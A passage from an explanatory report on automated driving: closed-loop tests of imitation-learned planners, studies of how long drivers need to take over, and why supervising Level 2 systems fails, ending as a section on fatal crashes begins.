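| Driving in video generated by a learned model | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The network that copied recordings had the lowest error on recorded drives and was by far the worst at returning to its lane.

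Cao and colleagues built a test that falls between open and closed loop and needs fewer resources than a closed-loop test. It scores a plan from a recorded moment, then scores further plans from computer-generated views around the place the human driver reached four seconds later, up to 2 metres to either side. One planner scored 62.3 out of 100 on real images and 61.0 on generated images from the same positions, so using generated images had little effect on the score. From the shifted positions it scored 44.2. The change of position is the more likely cause of that drop, though some of it could be because the moments four seconds later were harder. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, a useful but modest improvement on the 70% explained by the best open-loop score.

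### A test of recovery at junctions

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a car has to correct itself in the middle of a turn. They collected 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings, and ran six published research models on them. A turn counted as failed if the car caused a collision, left the road, missed the turn, stalled or never reached the junction.

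Four of the models had scores on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built on recorded drives, where 86–95% of their planned turns succeeded. In closed loop, the same four passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100% of turns. About nine in ten failed turns involved no collision with another vehicle, so other traffic was seldom the cause.

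One measurement comes close to showing directly that errors compound. Inside junctions, one model's planned path left a 1-metre corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of moments when the car was where the human had been, but in 12% of moments when the model's own driving had determined the car's position.

The researchers then tested each model on turns it normally passed, deliberately rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. This caused three models to fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns, respectively. Each model was vulnerable to rotation in only one direction, and shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres made almost no difference. Geometry helps explain why rotation had a larger effect, because a car pointing 4 degrees off course moves about 70 centimetres sideways over 10 metres if nothing corrects it.

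The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, rotating a failing model's plans, usually by less than 2 degrees, to cancel the car's heading error. This rescued 7 of 10, 9 of 19 and 20 of 42 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 0, 2 and 1. On the straight approach to the junction, the models had mostly corrected their errors without help. In these tests, small errors grew where the task was harder and the correction was too weak.

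DAgger helped considerably. The team started with openpilot's lane-keeping network, which is not designed for turning at junctions and passed 19% of turns in one simulator. Training on recorded human drives raised this to 51%, and DAgger with some added speed rules raised it to 76%. The final network passed 56% and 47% of turns in the two simulators not used for that training. Leaving out the examples from the network's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points, but removing the speed rules made no clear difference to turning.

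Gao and colleagues next tried artificial recovery data, pushing the car off its line at junctions and labelling the path back. After training, the network recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a network trained equally long without this data. But it did no better on ordinary turns in any of the simulators, and in one its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower. It had come to rely more on the navigation route, which in one simulator lies metres away from the lane at corners. Learning to recover from artificial pushes evidently differs from learning to correct errors that the network itself makes, although most of these extra training experiments used a single run.

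Artificial shifts still have some value. In related work on the same openpilot network, *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported an average score of 0.91 out of 1 on 433 simulated scenes. The score fell by 0.12 without examples of the network correcting its own driving, and by 0.06 without artificially shifted views of recorded drives. The training improved only steering. The car caused a front collision in about 15 scenes both before and after DAgger, and in 76 when the researchers switched off a separate rule that slows it for the vehicle ahead. They did not test whether the same method could teach braking.

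### From the simulator to the road

The best road evidence comes from comma.ai, which put both of its simulator-trained networks into openpilot. About 500 users made some 87,000 trips over roughly two months, with the system switched on for about half the distance. Steering learned in simulation is therefore usable on real roads, although conventional cruise control handled the speed. Openpilot is a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise, and the usage figures do not separate errors the software corrected from errors the driver corrected. Waymo's ChauffeurNet also drove a real car in a demonstration.

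Beyond that, there is little evidence. Cao and colleagues say they have not shown that their test predicts performance on real roads. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) says that real-world use of simulator-trained driving software is limited and that many studies rely only on simulation or replayed data.

Recovery depends on the car as well as the network. When Gao and colleagues changed the controller that converts plans into steering in one simulator, their network passed only half as many turns. Real driving adds steering delay and wind, so comma.ai varied both during training. Simulated traffic can also exaggerate failures. In the *Lao Siji* tests, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so a car that set off late from a stop could be hit from behind by a vehicle whose real driver would have braked.

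*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* proposes a more direct test, which starts a simulated car at a known offset and angle. The car counts as recovered if, within 5 seconds, it gets within half a metre of the lane centre and 5 degrees of the lane's direction, and stays there for a second. Engineers could run the same test with a real car on a closed track and compare its recovery rate with the simulated car's at each offset.

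## How long does a driver need to take over?

If the software does not correct its own error, the driver has to. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers first braked or steered an average of 2.7 seconds after a takeover request or a critical event. But drivers may need more than half a minute to steer steadily again, and some respond several times more slowly than the average. Almost all of the measurements also come from simulators, and the drivers were usually warned.

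### How a takeover experiment works

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, sometimes a complete car body facing a wall of screens. After some practice, the volunteer switches on the automation on a virtual motorway and turns to a side task, such as writing an email, playing Tetris or picking out one shape among many similar ones. Then the car sounds a tone and shows a symbol on the dashboard. Two crashed vehicles are in the lane ahead. The researchers set the time budget by choosing how far away the vehicles are when the tone sounds. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, reviewed 83 articles on takeovers and found that the most common budget was 7 seconds.

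Cameras and sensors then record the volunteer looking up from the task, finding the road, putting hands on the wheel, and braking or steering. Takeover time usually ends with the first braking or steering action, but researchers disagree about what counts as one. The most common rule requires the driver to turn the wheel by 2 degrees or press the brake pedal 10% of the way down. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* and found steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees. Gripping the wheel could be enough to pass the lowest threshold, while a gentle lane change might take a while to reach the highest, so two laboratories could report different times for the same behaviour.

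Drivers are not yet driving normally at any of these moments. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, switched off the automation in a simulator and analysed how 37 drivers steered during the next minute. The drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds. Corrections then rose sharply, and steering became stable only after 35–40 seconds. At 70 mph, the speed limit on the virtual motorway, a car travels about 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds. The motorway had only gentle curves, so drivers could settle in slowly, but a driver who has to swerve around a stopped car must do it near the start of this period.

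### What makes drivers faster or slower

The 129 studies tested 4,556 people and produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than these averages do. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

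Because the experiments differ in so many ways, the most informative comparisons are between conditions within the same study. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby (few studies) | 0.49 s slower |
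| Visual side task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |

Handheld devices delay a takeover partly because the driver has to put them down. McDonald and colleagues describe the driver looking for somewhere to leave the device, moving it there and only then reaching for the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. They recommend banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

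Drivers also take over much faster when the situation is urgent. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent scenarios, where drivers had at most 8 seconds before a collision or were told to react as fast as possible. In the least urgent scenarios, they averaged 3.95 seconds. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors or adjust their seating position first, so a slow takeover in a relaxed test doesn't mean the driver couldn't have taken over faster.

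The overall average may be too low for real roads, because people take over faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, researchers tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had just practised. A driver using a Level 3 system on a real road may go weeks without a request to take over. That driver's response is probably more like a volunteer's first attempt, which takes about one second longer than the next.

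Drivers take longer to take over in traffic because they have to decide whether to brake or change lanes. In an experiment by Körber and others, younger drivers without a side task took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A pooled analysis by Gold and others suggests that takeover times are longest at about 16 vehicles per kilometre. At that density, drivers can't easily tell whether there is room to change lanes, whereas the choice is more obvious on an emptier or fuller road.

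Alcohol slows takeovers and worsens the driving that follows, according to an experiment that McDonald and colleagues reviewed. The evidence on age is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in side tasks.

### Why more time makes drivers slower but safer

Each extra second of time budget lengthens takeover time by about 0.27 seconds, according to McDonald and colleagues, who compared budgets from 3 to 30 seconds. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because an experiment with a 5-second budget cannot record an 8-second takeover. Even if the whole increase is real, drivers use only about a quarter of the extra time before acting and have the rest for braking or steering.

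Suppose a car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, the time budget is B, and the driver starts braking after time t. The car then has a distance of v × (B − t) left. Setting this equal to the braking distance, v² ÷ 2a, gives the deceleration a that the driver needs:

a = v ÷ (2 × (B − t))

In a 2013 experiment by Gold and others, drivers travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second) took over after an average of 2.10 seconds when given 5 seconds' warning, and 2.89 seconds when given 7. With 2.9 seconds left, the first group would need to brake at 33.3 ÷ (2 × 2.9), or about 5.7 m/s², to stop in time. The second group took over 0.8 seconds later but would need only 4.1 m/s². A longer warning also leaves more room for slow drivers. With 5 seconds' warning, a driver who takes 3 seconds to take over needs 8.3 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road.

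The studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed fit this calculation. With short time budgets, drivers came closer to a collision, braked and swerved harder, wandered more in their lane and crashed more often. They were also more likely to brake than to steer around the obstacle. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) likewise conclude in *It's about time!* that earlier takeover requests enable safer responses to conflicts. A fast takeover can be a bad sign, because drivers act fastest when they are already in danger.

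Drivers distracted by a side task also tend to brake instead of steering after they take over, and to leave smaller safety margins. They may be braking to buy time while they decide what to do, or they may have noticed the problem too late to do anything else. McDonald and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. A quicker alert would help drivers who notice late, but it would do less for a driver who has looked up and is still undecided.

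In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, a range that includes the 10-second takeover period in UN rules. They subtracted each study's average takeover time from its recommended budget. Takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds, and the remainder, which they call the takeover buffer, averaged 6 seconds. By this estimate, drivers need more than twice as long after their first action as before it. However, the recommendations rest on different criteria, and some researchers put comfort ahead of safety. In an experiment that tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

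Drivers take longer to take over when they have a larger time budget, but only up to a point. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and others, average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that a combination of safety, comfort and efficiency first improves with a longer budget and then gets worse, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They did not fit this proposal to data, and they expect safety to stay high even when the budget is longer than necessary, so it is weak evidence against giving drivers more time.

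A car can give the driver a long time to take over only if it detects the problem early. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensors that detect hazards further ahead, and expect only small gains from new kinds of alert.

### When the car gives no warning

In studies that directly compared takeovers with and without a takeover request, drivers took over only 0.58 seconds faster on average when they received one. That small difference makes silent failures, in which the car gives no request, look like a minor problem.

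That figure probably understates the difference for a driver who is looking away. Across all the studies, average takeover times were shorter without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds), probably because the experiments without requests mostly simulated Level 2 cars, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from those experiments.

Automation slows a driver's response even when the driver is watching the road. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) cites an earlier pooled analysis in which drivers of ordinary cars took about 1 second to respond to a sudden event. Drivers using cruise control or assisted steering took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds longer when the automation suddenly failed. A plausible explanation is that they first waited to see whether the car would react.

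If a driver isn't watching the road, the time until they look up is added to the time they need to take over. A takeover request would make them look up sooner, so the lack of one matters most for these drivers.

Few studies measure silent failures directly, so McDonald and colleagues use the Merat experiment as a substitute. In one drive, the automation switched itself off every 6 minutes, which drivers could learn to expect. In the other, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road ahead for at least 10 seconds. McDonald and colleagues treat the second drive as similar to a silent failure and report that drivers took 10–15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it.

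However, Merat and colleagues found about the same delays in both drives, so these figures do not measure the effect of having no warning. The drives differed in other ways. After the automation switched off because of inattention, drivers' gaze kept moving around for up to 40 seconds, they made fewer steering corrections, and their lowest speed averaged 26.5 metres per second, compared with 29.5 in the predictable drive. Inattention probably explains much of this, since these drivers had by definition just been looking away. A true silent failure can also be harder to notice, because the automation may stay on and keep steering along the wrong line.

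In a 2014 experiment, Strand and others made the automatic speed control fail without warning, either in a car that controlled only its speed or in one that also steered itself. After a complete failure, drivers of the self-steering car more often passed the point where they could no longer avoid a crash. The same part failed in both cars, which suggests that handing over the steering as well had left drivers less ready to brake.

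### Why the average misleads

Takeover times are skewed because there is a limit to how fast anyone can respond, but a slow driver can take several times the average. Statisticians often describe such data with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. An invented example has a median takeover time of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.45 for the logarithms. Its mean is 2.8 seconds, close to the average across the 129 studies.

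To find the share of drivers who take more than 5 seconds, divide the logarithm of 5 ÷ 2.5 by 0.45:

ln(2) ÷ 0.45 = 0.693 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 1.54

About 6% of a bell curve lies more than 1.54 standard deviations above the middle. The same method gives the other rows:

| Takeover time (illustrative) | Share of drivers who take longer |
|---|---|
| 2.8 s (the mean) | 41% |
| 4.5 s | 10% |
| 5 s | 6% |
| 7 s | 1.1% |
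| 10 s | 0.1% |

The 4.5-second row shows the longest delay that still lets a car at 30 metres per second stop for an obstacle 200 metres away. The average driver in this example would stop with plenty of room, but one driver in ten would hit the obstacle unless they steered around it.

A modest rise in the typical takeover time can greatly increase the share of drivers who are slow to take over. If a side task raised the median from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, the share of drivers taking more than 5 seconds would rise from 6% to 21%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, where conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82.

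Published averages also leave out participants who did not react at all. Suppose 2 drivers in 100 never respond and the rest follow the illustrative distribution. The published mean would still be 2.8 seconds, but about 2.1% of drivers would miss a 10-second budget instead of 0.1%.

Eriksson and colleagues argue that designers should allow for nearly the whole range of drivers, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, rather than the average. This is an improvement, but 1 takeover in 20 would still take longer than the limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from much rarer cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget. Experiments of the usual size are too small to measure such rare cases. If 1 takeover in 1,000 takes longer than 10 seconds, researchers who test 30 people once each would need about 33 experiments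 to expect one case.

### What simulators leave out

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Eriksson and colleagues compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla Model S on Autopilot on British motorways. Both groups received spoken and visual requests to take back control every 30 to 45 seconds. None of the requests was urgent, and drivers could wait until they felt it was safe. On the road, a safety driver sat in the passenger seat.

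| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest takeover | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest takeover | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The Tesla drivers on the motorway took over about 1.5 seconds faster than the drivers in the simulator. Real danger may have made them act sooner, but the groups also differed in other ways. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, while the Tesla drivers could brake or push a stalk beside the wheel. The Tesla drivers had also completed extra training and had used driver-assistance systems before. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge these differences but attribute most of the gap to the driving environment.

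They also report a correlation of 0.97 between the simulator and road times and conclude that simulators are valid for this kind of research. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and two sorted lists with similar shapes will almost always correlate strongly. The result supports the idea that takeover times are skewed in both settings, but it doesn't test whether the same drivers or conditions are slow in both.

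Reports from companies testing their own automated cars give even shorter times. Google's professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to automation failures in 272 events. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from another set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But test drivers are trained to watch for failures and expect them, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a private owner would respond while reading or thinking about something else.

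Simulators could make drivers look slower or faster than they would be on the road. Volunteers know that a mistake won't hurt anyone, which may make them slower to act. They also know they are in an experiment about automated driving and that something is likely to happen. In the few studies that tested this, drivers who could anticipate a request to take over responded about half a second faster. Sessions are also too short to reproduce the effect of months in which the automation has worked every time. Merat's volunteers, for example, were taking part in their third study of the same automation. No experiment has surprised an ordinary owner with a silent failure at motorway speed after months of uneventful driving. Researchers cannot ethically stage that on a public road, so the evidence has to come from crash investigations and recordings of everyday driving.

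## Why do people who are told to watch the road fail to act?

When a Level 2 car gives no alarm, whether the driver prevents a crash depends on where they were already looking and what they expected the car to do. Many drivers who fail to prevent one had looked away. But in a Swedish test-track experiment, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it, and nearly all of those drivers said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

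### Why good automation gets poor supervision

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", a paper mainly about industrial control rooms. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including the job of stepping in when the automation fails. The operator then gets little practice and has to take over in the situations that are hardest to handle. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) apply this to cars in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They argue that as the automation improves, drivers pay less attention to it and to the traffic, and become less able to resume control.

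For most car owners, who still do plenty of driving by hand, losing practice is probably a smaller problem than losing attention. Inattention is harder to prevent because drivers have reasons to stop watching. In "Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" (1997), Parasuraman and Riley classed overreliance on automation as "misuse". A driver who has watched the car steer through 1,000 bends without needing a correction can reasonably conclude that watching the next one is very unlikely to matter, but the exception may be fatal. The NTSB found that the Ford driver in San Antonio, who repeatedly looked away from the road before hitting a stopped car, had relied too much on the automation.

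Even a driver who wants to keep watching will find it hard. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour, they began to miss more of them. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) concludes from early studies like this that people are very poor at monitoring. It also cites evidence that drivers respond more slowly to hazards when using adaptive cruise control, which manages the car's speed and following distance. Pilots also monitor automation for hours, but they usually have longer to sort out a problem. The psychologist Steve Casner told Scientific American that a driver has about one second when something appears in front of the car.

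### Rare hazards are easier to miss

People can also miss a hazard while looking at the road. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed viewers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second. After each clip, viewers said whether it contained something a driver would have to respond to, such as a braking car or an animal. The same 16 viewers missed 18% of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 40% when only 4% did. In a later experiment, 32 other viewers missed 37% of hazards when 1 clip in 10 contained one, and 57% when 1 in 100 did.

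The viewers had not become worse at telling hazards from ordinary scenes. They had raised their threshold for reporting a hazard, much as an engineer might raise a car's threshold for braking. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It takes the share of hazards that viewers spot (hits) and the share of harmless clips that they call hazardous (false alarms), and converts each into a position on a bell curve, written z:

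sensitivity = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

threshold = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) ÷ 2

When hazards appeared in half the clips, z was 0.90 for hits and −1.36 for false alarms. When they appeared in 4% of clips, z was 0.25 for hits and −2.17 for false alarms. Sensitivity, the difference between the two z values, therefore barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.42, while the threshold for reporting a hazard rose from 0.23 to 0.96. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. This strategy was sensible in the laboratory, because "no hazard" is nearly always the right answer when hazards are rare.

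Warning viewers about the effect and urging them to look for rare hazards made no significant difference. Feedback mattered more. When the researchers stopped telling viewers after each clip whether they had been right, viewers missed 27% of hazards when hazards were rare and 24% when they were common, rates too close to tell apart. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers give themselves feedback each time they realise they did not need to brake. A Level 2 driver probably gets more of this feedback, because each time the car slows by itself, the driver learns that stepping in was unnecessary.

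A follow-up study, *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found that viewers were less likely to report a hazard when hazards were rare, at every level of danger.

It is uncertain how much of this applies in a car. The viewers sat at computers, saw each scene only briefly and had no automation to supervise. The 57% figure also rests on only five hazards per person. Even if drivers missed hazards at the same rates, rarer errors would still be an improvement. In 1,000 clips, viewers would miss about 37 hazards if 100 appeared, and about 6 if 10 appeared. If better automation made hazards ten times rarer, missed hazards would become only about six times rarer.

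### Losing track of what the car is doing

Some drivers don't act because they misunderstand what the automation is doing, which researchers call mode confusion. A driver who doesn't realize the car has stopped steering may let it drift. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* mentions notorious aviation cases in which pilots misunderstood or failed to notice what the autopilot was doing.

Drivers have many chances to make the same mistake. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The system was working for about 31 hours and was switched on but temporarily inactive for about one hour. Drivers caused some of these pauses themselves. In the earliest software, the automatic steering could also cut out in tunnels, in bends, or at exits without lane lines.

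Drivers can also switch the automation off by accident. Tesla's Autopilot checks that a driver's hands are on the wheel by sensing a slight turning force, and one owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said it was sometimes hard to satisfy this check without disengaging Autopilot. None of this evidence establishes how often drivers lose track of which mode the car is in, or how many crashes result. Mode confusion also can't explain why a driver who knows the automation is on, and sees an obstacle, still does nothing.

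### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The most important results come from 76 drivers in two of them. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later timed each reaction from videos of these drivers (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021).

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat acted as the automation. The researchers told participants to supervise the car continuously and to step in whenever necessary, for example if an object was in the lane. Sixteen participants got these instructions in writing, and the other 60 had classroom training. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a message to watch the road. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel, with a reminder if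 they let go for more than 5 seconds.

For 30 minutes the XC90 drove itself without needing help. Then it came over a crest, and the participants could see an object in their lane about 200 metres ahead, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable replica of a stationary car. A few seconds later, the car in front blocked their view of it. When the participants were about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, from the object, the car in front suddenly left the lane. The XC90 neither braked nor gave a warning. Braking hard at 7 m/s² from the XC90's speed takes about 27 metres, so a driver who wanted to stop had about 1.7 seconds to start braking. Nearly everyone who acted steered around the object instead.

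| Drivers who crashed | Stationary car | Rubbish bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to hold the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Did not have to hold it | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| All | 8 of 30 (27%) | 13 of 46 (28%) | 21 of 76 (28%) |

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. Yet about a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

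Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, despite being told otherwise before the test. Participants also rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed.

The high-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same point, typically 7 to 8 seconds before reaching the object, but the high-trust drivers took longer to act. The median low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object. The median high-trust driver travelled about 16 metres further before steering, and began only 1.1 seconds before reaching it.

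Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers judge urgency partly by how fast an object expands in their view, and wait for faster expansion before acting if they expect their own car to brake. An object of width w at distance d, approached at speed v, expands at a rate of roughly w × v ÷ d². A car 1.8 metres wide, approached at 70 km/h, expands by about 0.6 degrees per second at 60 metres and 2.2 degrees per second at 30 metres. A driver who waits for the faster expansion has used half of the roughly 3 seconds available at 60 metres. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a similar result by Bianchi Piccinini and others, in which drivers whose adaptive cruise control failed without warning braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for the car ahead.

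Participants rated their trust after the event, so someone who had just hit an obstacle may have reported high trust to explain why they did nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and failing to act as an association only. Some participants may also have done nothing because they assumed that, with a safety driver behind them, nobody would let them crash.

The experiment doesn't rule out inattention as a cause either. Shortly before the object first came into view, about 70% of the drivers who later crashed were looking at the road, compared with 86% of the others. Most of those who crashed had also looked at the road relatively little during the previous half-hour. High trust may have caused both the earlier inattention and the later delay in acting. The experiment does show that getting a driver's eyes back on the road, and even their hands on the wheel, is not always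 enough to prevent a crash.

### What drivers do on real roads

The most reassuring evidence comes from Teslas on public roads. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Lex Fridman's team at MIT examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found that 8,729 involved "tricky situations" that could in theory have led to a crash. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of these and responded promptly in another 4.5%, according to Rei's summary in *MIT Study*. The remaining 4.9% fell into an "other" category, and the team found no slow responses or missed hazards. It concluded that drivers did not seem to trust Autopilot so much that their supervision suffered significantly.

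If an event never occurs in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Finding no misses here means the true rate could be as high as about one miss in 2,900 tricky situations. The cars travelled about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, or 13 miles per tricky situation, so the result is compatible with one missed hazard every 37,500 miles or so.

The choice of cases is a bigger limitation. The team looked for tricky situations around disengagements, but a driver who overlooks an error without consequence may not disengage. Drivers can also anticipate only problems they can see coming. The Volvo experiment tested a harder problem, an obstacle that came back into view with 3 seconds left to react.

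The drivers were also unusual. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer points out that the team recruited owners through forums, social networks and word of mouth. Other participants borrowed cars from MIT after passing checks on their criminal and driving records, and received more training than a typical buyer. This selection problem is real, although the article is openly hostile and its suggestion that Tesla enthusiasts were on their best behaviour is speculation. Fridman's team acknowledged that Autopilot's imperfections may also have helped keep drivers alert. If so, Bainbridge's argument implies that the same people would supervise a better system less carefully.

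Field studies that measured distraction directly are less reassuring. Researchers who analysed 290 occasions when Tesla drivers took over from Autopilot found that drivers looked away from the road more while it was on, InsideEVs reported. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

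Reagan and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT, later combined data from that first group with data from two more groups, who drove after Volvo updated the software. The researchers measured the share of time drivers spent using their eyes and hands for something other than driving, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's screen, eating or grooming.

| Share of time distracted | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
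|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 13% | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15% | 32% | 19% | 34% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. IIHS's own news release, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), leaves out the earlier result and says that all three groups were more distracted when using the system.

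Some of these figures come from very little driving. Group B's 25% is based on about 36 minutes with Pilot Assist across ten people, and Group A's 19% on about an hour. Group C's figures are more reliable because they cover almost 26 hours, but its members drove more on motorways and had training that emphasised the system's benefits. In Group B, the increase came from tasks such as eating and grooming, while use of phones and the car's controls fell. Drivers also chose when to switch on Pilot Assist, so easier roads could explain part of the difference if they preferred to use it on quiet stretches.

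A separate study followed 14 new Autopilot users over about 12,000 miles. According to IIHS, they triggered 26% more attention reminders per 1,000 miles in the fourth week than in the first, but responded to them faster. They also looked away from the road more often in the seconds around each reminder as the weeks passed.

Automating the steering may make more difference than automating the speed. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers of a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control also looked at their phones more as they got used to the system, but they were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving unaided.

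These results conflict less than they seem to. Fridman's team judged how drivers responded when they took over, while Reagan and colleagues measured the share of time drivers spent on other things. Someone who eats for a quarter of the journey but looks up before every junction could count as vigilant in the first study and distracted in the second. Neither study provides much evidence about sudden silent failures, when a few seconds of distraction would matter most.

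Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable field study of hands-free systems or of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The closest evidence on hands-free driving comes from a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. Drivers supervising a hands-off system responded later to hazards, with less time left before a collision, than when they drove themselves. When driving by hand, most acted ahead of the hazard. Much of the research on Full Self-Driving relies on interviews, such as the 103 that Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025) analysed. Drivers can describe in interviews what they think they are doing, but they can't reliably report their own inattention.

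### The rescues that nobody records

Many owners would say they routinely step in when the car makes a mistake. Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described taking over to avoid objects, a building, a train and a pedestrian. Even in the Volvo experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle without any warning. Crash investigators see only the cases in which nobody prevented the crash, so their files make drivers look worse at supervising than they are.

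Crash rates combine the quality of the automation with the quality of the supervision, so they don't measure either one alone. Suppose one car makes a dangerous error every 500 miles and its driver misses 1 error in 1,000. It will crash once every 500,000 miles. Another car that makes an error every 50,000 miles, with a driver who misses 1 in 10, will crash just as often, even though its driver is 100 times more likely to miss an error.

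Researchers would have to count the rescues to tell these cases apart. Manufacturers have recorded takeovers by their own test drivers, including the takeovers that Liang and colleagues used, but a private owner who brakes in time usually has no reason to report it. The car's log may record the braking, but researchers can't tell from it what would have happened otherwise. Counting every takeover as a rescue would overstate the number of rescues, because drivers also take over to leave the motorway, out of caution or by accident. Even in Fridman's data, fewer than half of the disengagements involved a tricky situation.

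## What happened in fatal crashes where a human was meant to intervene?

For three fatal crashes, the NTSB has established to a fraction of a second what the car's sensors detected and what the person at the wheel did. In each, neither the automation nor the person supervising it braked in time for something in the car's path. In a fourth fatal crash, in Texas in June 2026, the driver created the danger by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

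### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never recognised

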